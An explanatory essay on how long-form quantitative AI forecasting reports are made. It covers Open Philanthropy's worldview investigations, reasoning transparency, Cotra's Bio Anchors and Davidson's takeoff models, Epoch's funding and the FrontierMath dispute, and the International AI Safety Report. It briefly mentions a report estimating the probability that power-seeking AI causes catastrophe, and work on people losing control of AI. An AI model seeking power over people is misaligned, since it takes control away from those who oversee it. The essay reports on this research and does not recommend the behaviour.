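# Long-form quantitative AI reports: how they are made, and how the practice spread from Open Philanthropy to research institutes, think tanks and governments

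## What a long-form quantitative AI report is and how Open Philanthropy made them

In a long-form quantitative AI report, a researcher uses a stated model or numerical estimates to answer a question about the future of AI, and explains the reasoning behind them. Typical questions are when AI systems will be able to do most human work, how much computing power that will take, and how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe. The form developed at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation now named Coefficient Giving, which began publishing such reports in 2020. Research institutes, think tanks and governments have since adopted the form or parts of it.

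Long-form quantitative AI reports have four conventions, though few reports follow all four equally well. The author sets out an explicit model (written assumptions and formulas from which a reader can recompute the result), or at least an estimate with its derivation. The author also says how uncertain the result is, usually with a probability or a range. Endnotes, appendices, spreadsheets and interview notes let readers check the reasoning. Finally, people outside the team read and criticise the work (external review).

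### Why a funder wanted such reports

Open Philanthropy gives to causes that are hard to compare, among them criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, global health and risks from AI. In a post on the unsolved questions behind its grantmaking, it described how it compared opportunities across these areas as "very intuitive and heuristic". Part of the difficulty was the kind of uncertainty involved. Everyone agrees on how to bet on a fair coin. The post also gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that dramatically alters the course of civilisation, would arrive within 20 years. But its author based that figure on mixed evidence and gut feeling, and knew of no further work that would narrow it much. Open Philanthropy had not settled whether the same decision method suits both cases.

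Open Philanthropy's working answer was worldview diversification, which it explains as putting significant resources behind the most promising causes under each worldview it finds highly plausible, instead of backing a single best guess. Someone still has to decide how much each worldview gets, and the sums were large. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, a yearly review by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and the chief executive at the time, reported over $200 million in recommended grants for 2019. Karnofsky also repeated an earlier judgement that more than half of all available capital might well go to "long-termist" giving, which aims at good outcomes for civilisation in the long run.

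The reports came out of a research programme that Karnofsky called "worldview investigations". Its staff were to identify debatable beliefs that drove Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, such as that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036. They would then examine the arguments for and against each belief and write them up so that outsiders could understand and challenge them. Karnofsky thought it would be a major benefit if this changed the minds of either the staff or people who disagreed with them.

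A written model also helps colleagues find out what they disagree about. Two people who expect transformative AI in different decades can argue about the date for a long time without making progress. If both put their numbers into the same model, they may find that they agree on nearly everything except how fast computing power gets cheaper, and there is evidence on that question.

People can still disagree after a report has shown where their disagreement lies. Nearly all of the reports had appeared by the time Open Philanthropy (2023) announced an essay contest on AI, yet the employees who would judge the entries still held very different views. The announcement listed their probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less) would exist by 2043, which ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Their probabilities of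 an existential catastrophe, supposing AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. A year later, Open Philanthropy introduced a collection of its staff's writings on AI by saying that it had no institutional view on the subject. Commissioning such a report will therefore probably not settle an internal argument.

The work was also slow. Karnofsky admitted that it had proved much harder than the staff expected, even though they had expected it to be hard. The questions drew on several academic fields but didn't fit the methods of any one of them. An analyst had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any, get feedback from specialists, and keep deciding which sub-questions to study in depth and which to look at quickly. The team started on several questions about AI risk but ended up working on only one, whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was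 reasonably likely within a couple of decades. Open Philanthropy later paid for some of this work elsewhere, and records a grant of $188,558 for "worldview investigations" to Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in machine learning.

### Reasoning transparency

Open Philanthropy's guidelines for writing predate its AI reports. In December 2017 Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher there, published guidance on what he called reasoning transparency. He started from what readers need to know to decide how far an analysis should change their mind: whether the author presented the evidence fairly, how much expertise and what biases the author has, what shortcuts they took, and how confident they are in each claim. Scientific papers provide some of this information through methods sections and open data. But Muehlhauser observed that many give little indication of how confident their authors are,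 and some cite whole books without a page number.

Muehlhauser's model of thoroughness was a review of the Against Malaria Foundation by GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to Open Philanthropy. The review has 125 endnotes, a table of sources with archived copies, and a list of open questions. He thought most analysts shouldn't put in this much effort, so he made three main recommendations that take less.

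1. Open with a summary of the key takeaways, each linked to the section that argues for it.
2. Say which considerations matter most. Muehlhauser faulted his own earlier report on carbohydrates and obesity here, because readers could not tell that randomised trials had played the largest part in his conclusion.
3. Say how confident you are in each major claim, and what support you have for it.

The last of these takes up most of the guidance. Muehlhauser allows confidence to be expressed with anything from a loose word to a full statistical interval, and puts more effort into it for more important claims. "Plausible" is enough for a side remark. For the conclusion of a report on AI timelines, he gave a 70% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 120 years until high-level machine intelligence, and added that the estimate was unstable. In the main text of a report on insomnia, he wrote that his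 list of systematic reviews was fairly complete. He put a testable version in a footnote, saying he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews of a stated kind. He used such numbers to make clear what he was claiming, so that someone could later show him wrong, and did not ask readers to assume that the numbers were well calibrated.

Muehlhauser lists eighteen kinds of support an author might have for a claim. They include careful study of papers the author can judge, a quick skim of papers the author can barely judge, expert opinion, general intuition, and a source the author no longer remembers. Any of them is acceptable if the author discloses it. One of his examples begins "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", a phrase he says rarely appears in scientific papers. Another comes from his report on consciousness, where he said that he had held his four main philosophical assumptions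 before he began, so that readers would not mistake them for findings. A short account of the research process is often enough, such as a note that the author spent less than an hour on a review and looked only at one trusted collection.

Four secondary recommendations follow, each with the proviso "when possible":

- Give quotations and page numbers, since a web page has no space limit.
- Publish data and code. One Open Philanthropy study of prisons and crime came with 800 megabytes of them.
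- Keep archived copies of sources, because links break.
- Publish transcripts or summaries of conversations with experts. Muehlhauser concedes that this often costs too much time, and that some experts will speak frankly only if they stay anonymous.

Muehlhauser's guidance covers two of the four conventions, stated uncertainty and material for checking. He does not ask for an explicit model, and none of his seven recommendations is about outside reviewers. So an author can follow all his advice and still publish an intuition that nobody else has examined, as long as they say so.

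Open Philanthropy also limited how much it published about its grants. Until September 2016 it generally published an in-depth account of each one. After that, it said, detailed accounts were no longer the default. The general reasons it gave for sometimes writing little about a grant included the staff time required and the discomfort of some grantees.

### The reports of 2020 to 2023

Seven reports make up the core of the series. *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* (Karnofsky) and *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger) list the first six among the output of 2020 and 2021.

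- Economic growth (June 2020). Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, asked what the pattern of growth over many millennia implies about the future. He fitted a mathematical model to a history of the world economy that starts in 10,000 BCE.
- The brain (September 2020). Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared estimates from four methods.
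- Timelines (2020, as a draft). Ajeya Cotra asked when developers could afford to train a transformative model, and combined an estimate of the computing power required with forecasts of algorithms, prices and budgets.
- Priors (2021). Tom Davidson asked what someone who ignored the technical details of AI should believe about its arrival. He took base rates from the history of other technologies and research fields.
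- Explosive growth (2021). Davidson asked whether AI could raise economic growth to about ten times the 2% a year that rich countries have averaged since 1900. He worked from economic growth theory and answered objections, and an appendix links to reviews by economists.
- Power-seeking AI (2021, as a draft). Joseph Carlsmith asked whether AI systems might seek power over people and cause an existential catastrophe. He broke the argument into premises and gave each a probability.
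- Takeoff (2023). Davidson asked how long it would take AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, and simulated the process with a model of computing power and investment.

Some of these reports depend on one another. Carlsmith wrote his brain report partly because Cotra needed a figure for her model. His report is also a good example of the form, because it uses all four conventions and its weak spots are easy to see.

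Carlsmith measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. His "mechanistic" method estimates the computing power needed to simulate the brain's workings in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The "functional" method starts with the computing power that artificial systems use to roughly match one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. For the "limit" method, he calculated an upper bound on the brain's computing power from its energy use and Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. He only briefly discussed a "communication" method, based on how much information moves around the brain.

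Carlsmith trusted the mechanistic estimates most, and these cluster between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that the task requires more than 10²¹. A single graphics chip of the time cost about $10,000 and delivered about 10¹⁴. He warned against inferring a date from this comparison, since a powerful enough computer is of little use until someone has created the software.

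He warned that his background was in philosophy, that he was no expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics, and that the conclusions were his own subjective synthesis. He had consulted more than 30 experts but had not rigorously tried to get a representative sample, and he suspected that his way of finding them favoured people who believed in lower requirements. Seven named people commented on early drafts or parts of them, and six unnamed neuroscientists read a later draft.

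With the experts' approval, Carlsmith also published notes of his conversations with them. One set, *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, records exchanges with an OpenAI researcher who was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Readers can check what an expert told Carlsmith, but they can less easily judge how independent the experts were.

### Parameter, sensitivity analysis, median and mode

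Four statistical terms recur in reports of this kind, and one invented example covers them. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the largest AI training run will use 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest. If computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, the answer is

years = log(1,000) ÷ log(*g*).

The target of 1,000 and the growth factor *g* are the parameters, the numbers the forecaster puts into the model. With *g* = 4, the wait is 5.0 years.

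A sensitivity analysis changes each parameter in turn to see which ones affect the result most. If *g* falls from 4 to 2, the wait doubles to 10.0 years. If instead the target rises tenfold, to 10,000, the wait grows only to 6.6 years. So the forecaster should spend any remaining research time on the growth factor. But this comparison depends on how far the forecaster moves each number. A fair test moves each parameter across the range of values the evidence supports, and choosing that range requires judgement.

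Now suppose that the forecaster is unsure about growth and spreads the probability over four values.

| Yearly growth factor | Probability | Years until 1,000 times | Chance of having arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 5.0 | 35% |
| 3 | 25% | 6.3 | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 10.0 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 17.0 | 100% |

The mode is the most likely date, here 5.0 years from now. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. In a table with so few rows, this is the first date at which the running total reaches half, here 6.3 years from now. The median is later than the mode because slow growth would delay the event by many years, while fast growth can bring it forward only a little. AI forecasts often have this lopsided shape. Two authors with identical beliefs can therefore report different headline dates if one uses the mode and the other uses the median,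 so readers need to know which statistic each author chose.

Real models have more parameters, and their makers often run them thousands of times with values drawn at random from each parameter's range (a Monte Carlo simulation). Open Philanthropy used such a model to decide how fast to spend money on global health and similar causes. Karnofsky says its parameters include the expected return on the funder's assets and how quickly other donors increase their giving. The model informed a decision to allocate $100 million to GiveWell's top charities.

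### The scientific assessment and the foresight scenario

Governments had been buying advice about uncertain futures for decades before 2020, mostly in two other forms.

In a scientific assessment, a panel of experts summarises existing research for governments and says where specialists agree and disagree. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations' weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. It assesses published research, without conducting its own, and attaches standard terms for confidence and likelihood to its findings. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The procedure is slow, but it makes the findings hard for participating governments to dismiss as somebody else's opinion.

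A foresight scenario is an account of one way the future could go. Herman Kahn developed the technique for military planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Planners usually write several scenarios that differ on a few large uncertainties, then ask how a policy would fare in each. Many planners refuse to assign probabilities to the scenarios, because readers would then prepare only for the most likely one.

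Open Philanthropy's reports share features with both assessments and scenarios. Carlsmith's brain report surveys a literature and records where experts differ, as an assessment does, but it ends with his own probability, which no panel has endorsed. Cotra looked decades ahead, as a scenario writer does, but she wanted to know how likely each date was. Open Philanthropy wanted the reports mainly for these probabilities, because it had to decide how to divide its money. An official used to assessments will want to know who else endorses the number, and a scenario planner may doubt that anyone should have given one.

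## Who commissions the report, who pays and who reads it

Before anyone builds a model, someone has to decide who commissions the report, who pays for it, who will read it and who approves the final text. One organisation can fill all four roles, or they can be split among several. This arrangement affects what the author is free to publish and how far a reader who doesn't know the people involved should trust the report.

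An early grant unrelated to AI shows how these roles can be split. In May 2014 the governor of Vermont signed a law requiring a state official to report on the consequences of legalising marijuana. The law supplied no money for the study. The official found $20,000, but a RAND researcher thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Good Ventures, the foundation that is still Open Philanthropy's largest funder, paid the missing $103,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*. So a state ordered the report, a foundation paid for most of it, and RAND wrote it for legislators in Vermont and in any other state with the same question. Open Philanthropy had doubts about the grant because the law guaranteed that somebody would write a report anyway, and RAND's rates seemed fairly high. A funder in this position pays only for the improvement over the report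 that would otherwise have been written, and it can't compare the two because the cheaper one is never produced.

For its AI reports, Open Philanthropy filled all four roles itself. Carlsmith joined at the beginning of 2019, as the worldview investigations team was forming, and later led it. When he left, he described the team's purpose and recalled an early summary of its hypotheses that circulated in the office: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." At one of its first meetings, the team decided to write for a thoughtful person who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers. It modeled the reports on GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets. The team knew that most of its audience would never read the AI reports closely, but thought its own thinking would be healthier if people could.

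The reports are so long largely because they are written for this reader. A colleague who trusts the author needs only the conclusion and perhaps a page of reasons, but a distrustful stranger also needs the derivation and the sources. One weakness of the arrangement was that Open Philanthropy had been paying for work on AI risk since 2015, so a report that found the risk negligible would have implied that the client had spent years funding the wrong thing. The researchers may have been willing to write that, but outsiders have to take their word for it.

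### Epoch AI and its clients

Epoch AI took up the same kind of work as an independent organisation. According to its own *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine learning models. They founded Epoch in April 2022, after the success of their paper that year on the computing power used in training. Tom Davidson, who wrote three of Open Philanthropy's reports, was an adviser. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, was the fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without its own legal status. Epoch credits Rethink Priorities' operations staff with a core part of its early success.

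Open Philanthropy gave Epoch, then a new group, $1.96 million in June 2022. Epoch had 13 staff, or nine full-time equivalents, when it set out to raise $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023. A single Open Philanthropy grant in April 2023 came to $6.9 million, and others followed, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine Open Philanthropy grants, totaling about $47.8 million. The other listed donations with a stated sum total about $2.2 million. By that count, Open Philanthropy has supplied some 96% of Epoch's larger donations. The records differ on the date of one $4.1 million grant, which is April 2024 according to Epoch and February 2025 according to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*.

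Epoch also sells its services, and its client list would look odd for a grantmaker's research team:

- AI companies: Google DeepMind (a joint report and model evaluations), OpenAI, xAI and, for a small pilot, Anthropic.
- Public bodies: the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, in 2026, the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law.
- Investors and industry: Bridgewater's AI research unit, Sequoia Capital Global Equities, and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry.

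Epoch says that it charges at least what industry consultants charge, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. It prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, especially in government, and asks for full editorial control over anything it publishes. Most of the work is meant for publication, but Epoch makes exceptions, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. It doesn't recommend policies, but it will point out what a policy would do. Epoch gives the example of a rule that applies to any developer above a certain level of computing power. It might estimate how many developers the rule would affect, and add that the threshold must rise if the government wants to keep that number small.

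Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, arguing that they would gain value in the futures where its work matters most. That may be sensible financial planning, but anyone reading an Epoch forecast of rapid AI growth should know that Epoch makes money if the growth happens.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch now promises to disclose every industry sponsorship and data agreement. It adopted this policy after announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of very hard mathematics problems, to which more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. The public learned of OpenAI's funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a model called o3 and claimed a score of about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch added an acknowledgement thanking OpenAI to the paper describing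 FrontierMath.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out the complaint. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and kept their problems out of ordinary email, and many people assumed that nobody outside Epoch would see the problems. But OpenAI had most of them, along with the solutions. Some contributors might well have refused to write for a company that could use their work to improve its models. One commenter explained that even if OpenAI never trained a model on the problems, it could run the test on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score. An outside test of the finished model measures how good it is, but helps the company much less in improving the next one. Another commenter objected only to the concealment, not to the money or the access.

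Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, answered in the same thread, "We made a mistake." He said that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who the funder was and what data it could see, and that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was involved, without naming it. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One reader told him to get that in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that even a written promise would not reassure him much, because he could not see how anyone would check it.

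Epoch AI's formal reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. For a set of 50 problems, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so that Epoch could test models independently. Besiroglu had written as if this set already existed. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician said that the set was still in development and that Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's 25% until it was ready. He personally believed the figure.

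The formal reply was more damaging than Besiroglu's on one point, because it showed that the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch had needed permission to name OpenAI in public, and had asked for it before the November announcement. But it could have told the mathematicians the fact they most needed, without the name, on the day it recruited them.

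Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, now tells readers of its FrontierMath figures that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. OpenAI is still a client of Epoch, and paid it in 2026 to audit the FrontierMath data. Although FrontierMath is a test, forecasters use test scores as evidence of progress, and a report's author can sign the same kind of contract. The contract should settle whether the author may name the client from the first day, who owns the data, and what contributors will be told before they agree to take part.

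### Rethink Priorities and the think tanks

Rethink Priorities had its own AI governance and strategy team, which worked closely with Epoch in its first year. The team later launched the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), as announced in Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. IAPS is a think tank whose stated aim is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. According to IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, its staff write long studies from their own research agendas and quick briefings when a decision-maker needs one, and some of the work stays private. The briefings differ from Open Philanthropy's practice because the reader chooses the question and the deadline.

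Open Philanthropy gave IAPS $2.9 million for salaries and running costs, and added $828,049 in April 2024. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, but it exists partly to recommend policies, so a sceptic can suspect it of choosing evidence that suits its recommendations. Epoch recommends no policies, but a sceptic can suspect it of going easy on its clients because it does take money from for-profit organisations.

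Much larger sums went to think tanks that write for the American government. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technologies relevant to national security. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the guidance on reasoning transparency, investigated the grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. He thus helped to create one of Washington's main sources of reports on AI. CSET's first head was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

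Good Ventures records a further $8 million for CSET, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.9 million. CSET named Open Philanthropy as its main funder and put its total funds for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. By then it had over 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

Matheny later became president of RAND, and Open Philanthropy's money followed him there. Good Ventures' grant pages on RAND include these gifts:

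- *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*: $5.5 million in April 2023.
- *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*: $10.5 million in October 2023.
- *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*: $2.5 million in April 2024.
- *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*: $6 million in August 2024.
- *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*: $2.5 million in May 2025.

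Open Philanthropy left the spending of all five to Matheny's discretion. He put the money into a training programme in technology policy, a centre for research on China, a fund for research that policymakers need, and similar projects. At RAND, Open Philanthropy chose a person whose earlier work had impressed it and let him choose the questions, whereas in Vermont the funder knew which report it was buying and when it would arrive. The RAND arrangement gives the funder little say over any single report, but the funder still decides which institution can afford to write more of them.

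### The mandate from Bletchley

Governments commissioned their own report in November 2023. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, thirty countries agreed to support an international, independent report on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced AI. As host, the UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) followed in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second full edition, published in February 2026.

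The UK government provides the report's secretariat, and has promised to do so until the participating countries agree on a permanent home. The secretariat sits in the UK's AI Security Institute, with more staff at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an expert advisory panel. The readers are policymakers in those countries, some of which disagree about how to regulate AI. The report makes no policy recommendations.

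The writers considered comments on the 2025 edition from industry and from experts nominated by governments, so the British government claimed too much when it said there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The 2026 edition states, more plausibly, that the writing team had full discretion over the text and that the panel gave only technical feedback. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed a draft, and the writers decided which comments to use. Governments therefore have less control over the wording than they do in climate assessment, and less reason to feel bound by it.

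A client can shape a report through its scope without editing its text. The Bletchley declaration stressed risks from frontier AI, and after consultation the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to those risks, dropping bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio said that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would overlap less with a new United Nations panel on AI. These reasons are fair, but an official concerned mainly with copyright now needs a different report.

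### What became of Open Philanthropy's own team

The team that had written Open Philanthropy's reports wound down in the second half of 2025 as its members took other jobs. Davidson is now at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Cotra moved to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, where she works on the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, according to her staff profile, METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Carlsmith left for the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. A separate team that compared causes within catastrophic risk also closed in 2025, after managers concluded that it was not on track to answer their most important strategic questions.

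In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that he was sorry to lose the three authors but thought it a good sign that other organisations could now provide a home for such work. He also felt a growing need for researchers who could turn outside work into decisions about grants. His example was a good theoretical paper on how to use AI labour for AI safety, which would still leave a funder far from a spending plan. In a footnote, he called rebuilding an AI research team "a potential priority" for 2026. Other funders that buy all their analysis from outside would also need staff to read it and decide what to fund.

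Berger's letter is also a rare first-hand account of what changed a client's mind. He had worked mostly on global health and was at first sceptical about the importance of AI risk. He wrote that for several years he half expected progress to slow down, but it did not. He now thinks that colleagues and others who expected AGI soon have predicted events much better than he did. He says he benefited from the work of the authors who have left, but the evidence he cites for continued fast progress is mostly newer and from outside the organisation. It includes Epoch's index of AI capabilities and METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete.

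### How much the later makers inherited

It is tempting to tell this history as a family tree with Open Philanthropy at the root. The money supports that reading.

| Recipient | Dates of grants | Total from Open Philanthropy | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | from January 2019 | about $102 million | launch and general support |
| Epoch AI | June 2022 to October 2026 | about $48 million | mostly general support |
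| RAND | April 2023 to May 2025 | at least $27 million | at the president's discretion |
| IAPS | to April 2024 | about $3.7 million | salaries and running costs |

There is strong evidence that the practice spread from Open Philanthropy to Epoch. Nearly all of Epoch's large donations came from Open Philanthropy, which also provided an adviser who was writing such reports himself. From the start, Epoch aimed to build quantitative models of when advanced AI would arrive, the question Cotra had worked on. Rethink Priorities even had a team called Worldview Investigations, and one of its researchers, David Bernard, moved to Open Philanthropy in January 2024.

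Funding is much weaker evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence on the think tanks. The grant that launched CSET came more than a year before Open Philanthropy published its first big AI report, so CSET cannot have started as an imitation of that work. RAND had been writing for governments for decades before Open Philanthropy existed, and its Vermont study is typical of the work in which it was already expert. Some of the influence may have run the other way. IARPA funded large forecasting tournaments in the early 2010s, and Matheny knew that tradition before he encountered long-form AI reports.

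People have also moved between these organizations. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy supported early, moved the other way in July 2026 to run the funder's public policy work (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). So much movement makes it hard to say who learned a habit from whom.

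People from this network helped to write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which is intended for governments, but they were a minority of its 24-member writing group. The group included Davidson, his Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar, and Anson Ho, who helped to found Epoch. Jaime Sevilla, another of Epoch's founders, was an informal reviewer, and RAND was among the organisations that commented. None of the two lead writers or three chapter leads listed Open Philanthropy, Epoch or Forethought as their employer.

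Two well-known critics of AI forecasting also took part. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued against basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe, was in the same writing group as Davidson. His co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition drew on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has long done foresight work for its member governments, and by the Forecasting Research Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

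Citations are weak evidence that the practice spread from Open Philanthropy. Our World in Data uses Epoch's figures because they are useful, and presumably would even if Open Philanthropy had never written a report. The same is true of an official who copies a growth rate from Epoch's database into a briefing that has no model or probabilities.

Open Philanthropy built much of the supply of data on AI progress and gave several authors years to learn this kind of work. It can fairly claim credit for Epoch's approach, but much less for the International AI Safety Report, because the governments at Bletchley asked for a scientific assessment with a chair, nominated experts and no recommendations, a form that is decades older. The two kinds of report also differ in whose views they present. Carlsmith presented the conclusions of his brain report as his own judgement, whereas the 2026 safety report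 states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer, or even of its chair.

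## Building a model and finding the input that decides the result

Ajeya Cotra's report on the arrival of transformative AI is a good case for learning how such models work, because six years of data now show which of its inputs were right. She wrote the report, usually called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, mainly between May 2019 and July 2020. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, published the text with a model written in Python. She asked readers not to share the graphs on social media, since the report might contain errors and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Scott Alexander (2026) reviewed it six years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought that most of its assumptions had held up, but that its headline date, in the 2050s, was no longer plausible.

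*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group behind the scenario AI 2027, traces Cotra's basic idea back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a human brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra instead estimated the computation needed to train such a system, which is far more than is needed to run one for a second.

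### From anchors to a date

Cotra began with the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a transformative model using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so she used quantities from biology as stand-ins, which she called anchors. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ to train, so by this measure developers were close to a transformative model, if machines could learn as efficiently as children. The anchor at the other extreme is the computation of every nervous system in the history of animal evolution. Cotra put that near 10⁴¹ operations, although Alexander's review gives 10⁴⁵. She counted only nematodes, worms so numerous that including other animals would barely change the total.

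For the anchors in between, Cotra imagined an artificial network that uses about as much computing power as a brain. Its training requirement is a product:

training operations = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points.

The second factor, the horizon, is hard to estimate. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to run research projects may have to work for months before it gets any, which makes each data point months long. Cotra repeated the calculation for horizons from seconds to years. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so going from a one-second to a one-year horizon raises the requirement by seven and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

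Cotra then divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, as Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, *Grokking bioanchors*, explains. David Roodman read a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. If two estimates describe the same quantity, the usual Bayesian rule gives more weight to the more precise one, and the combined estimate is narrower than either. Cotra instead treated her anchors as rival theories and kept the whole spread between them. That is reasonable when at most one theory can be right, but a far-fetched anchor then keeps its share of the probability until somebody decides to remove it.

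Cotra then projected how much computing power a developer could buy in each future year by multiplying the number of operations a dollar would buy by the dollars a developer would spend on training one model. She also forecast how fast better algorithms would reduce the number of operations required. Forecasters often count that reduction as extra computing power and call the total "effective compute". Davidson defines it as software multiplied by physical compute, so one operation with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software.

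To get a date, she compared the computing power required with the computing power available in each year. For example, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by 2040 is the share of the requirement distribution at or below what a developer can buy in 2040. According to a summary posted with *Draft report on AI timelines*, the requirement was a probability distribution, but the computing power available in each year was a single number. Using a single number for available computing power later caused problems.

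Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the result was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median around 2050. Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives more points on the curve: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model left out the help AI systems might give in building their successors. Tom Davidson added it in 2023. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the mathematics of his model, which combines Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation. In each simulated year, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI systems then work alongside human researchers on chips and software, and investors spend more as they see what AI can earn. This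 raises effective compute for the following year, so AI can then do a larger share of tasks.

Two numbers largely determine how sharply this loop accelerates. One is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of tasks and an AI that can do all of them. Davidson's central estimate was a factor of 10,000, but he thought it could be much smaller. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he points out that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees perhaps could not do 20% of human tasks however well they were trained. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would cross the gap in less than a year and about a 60% chance that it would take less than five.

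The other number is the return on research, which *Takeoff speeds update* (John Crox, 2025) keeps at the model's starting value of 1.25. At that value, each doubling of research inputs yields 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If inputs grow 2.4 times a year, efficiency grows by 2.4 to the power 1.25, or about 3 times. In the extreme case where AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, a doubling of software efficiency doubles the research effort, which yields 1.25 further doublings, and each round is faster than the last. In Crox's updated run, effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, compared with five between 2022 and 2028.

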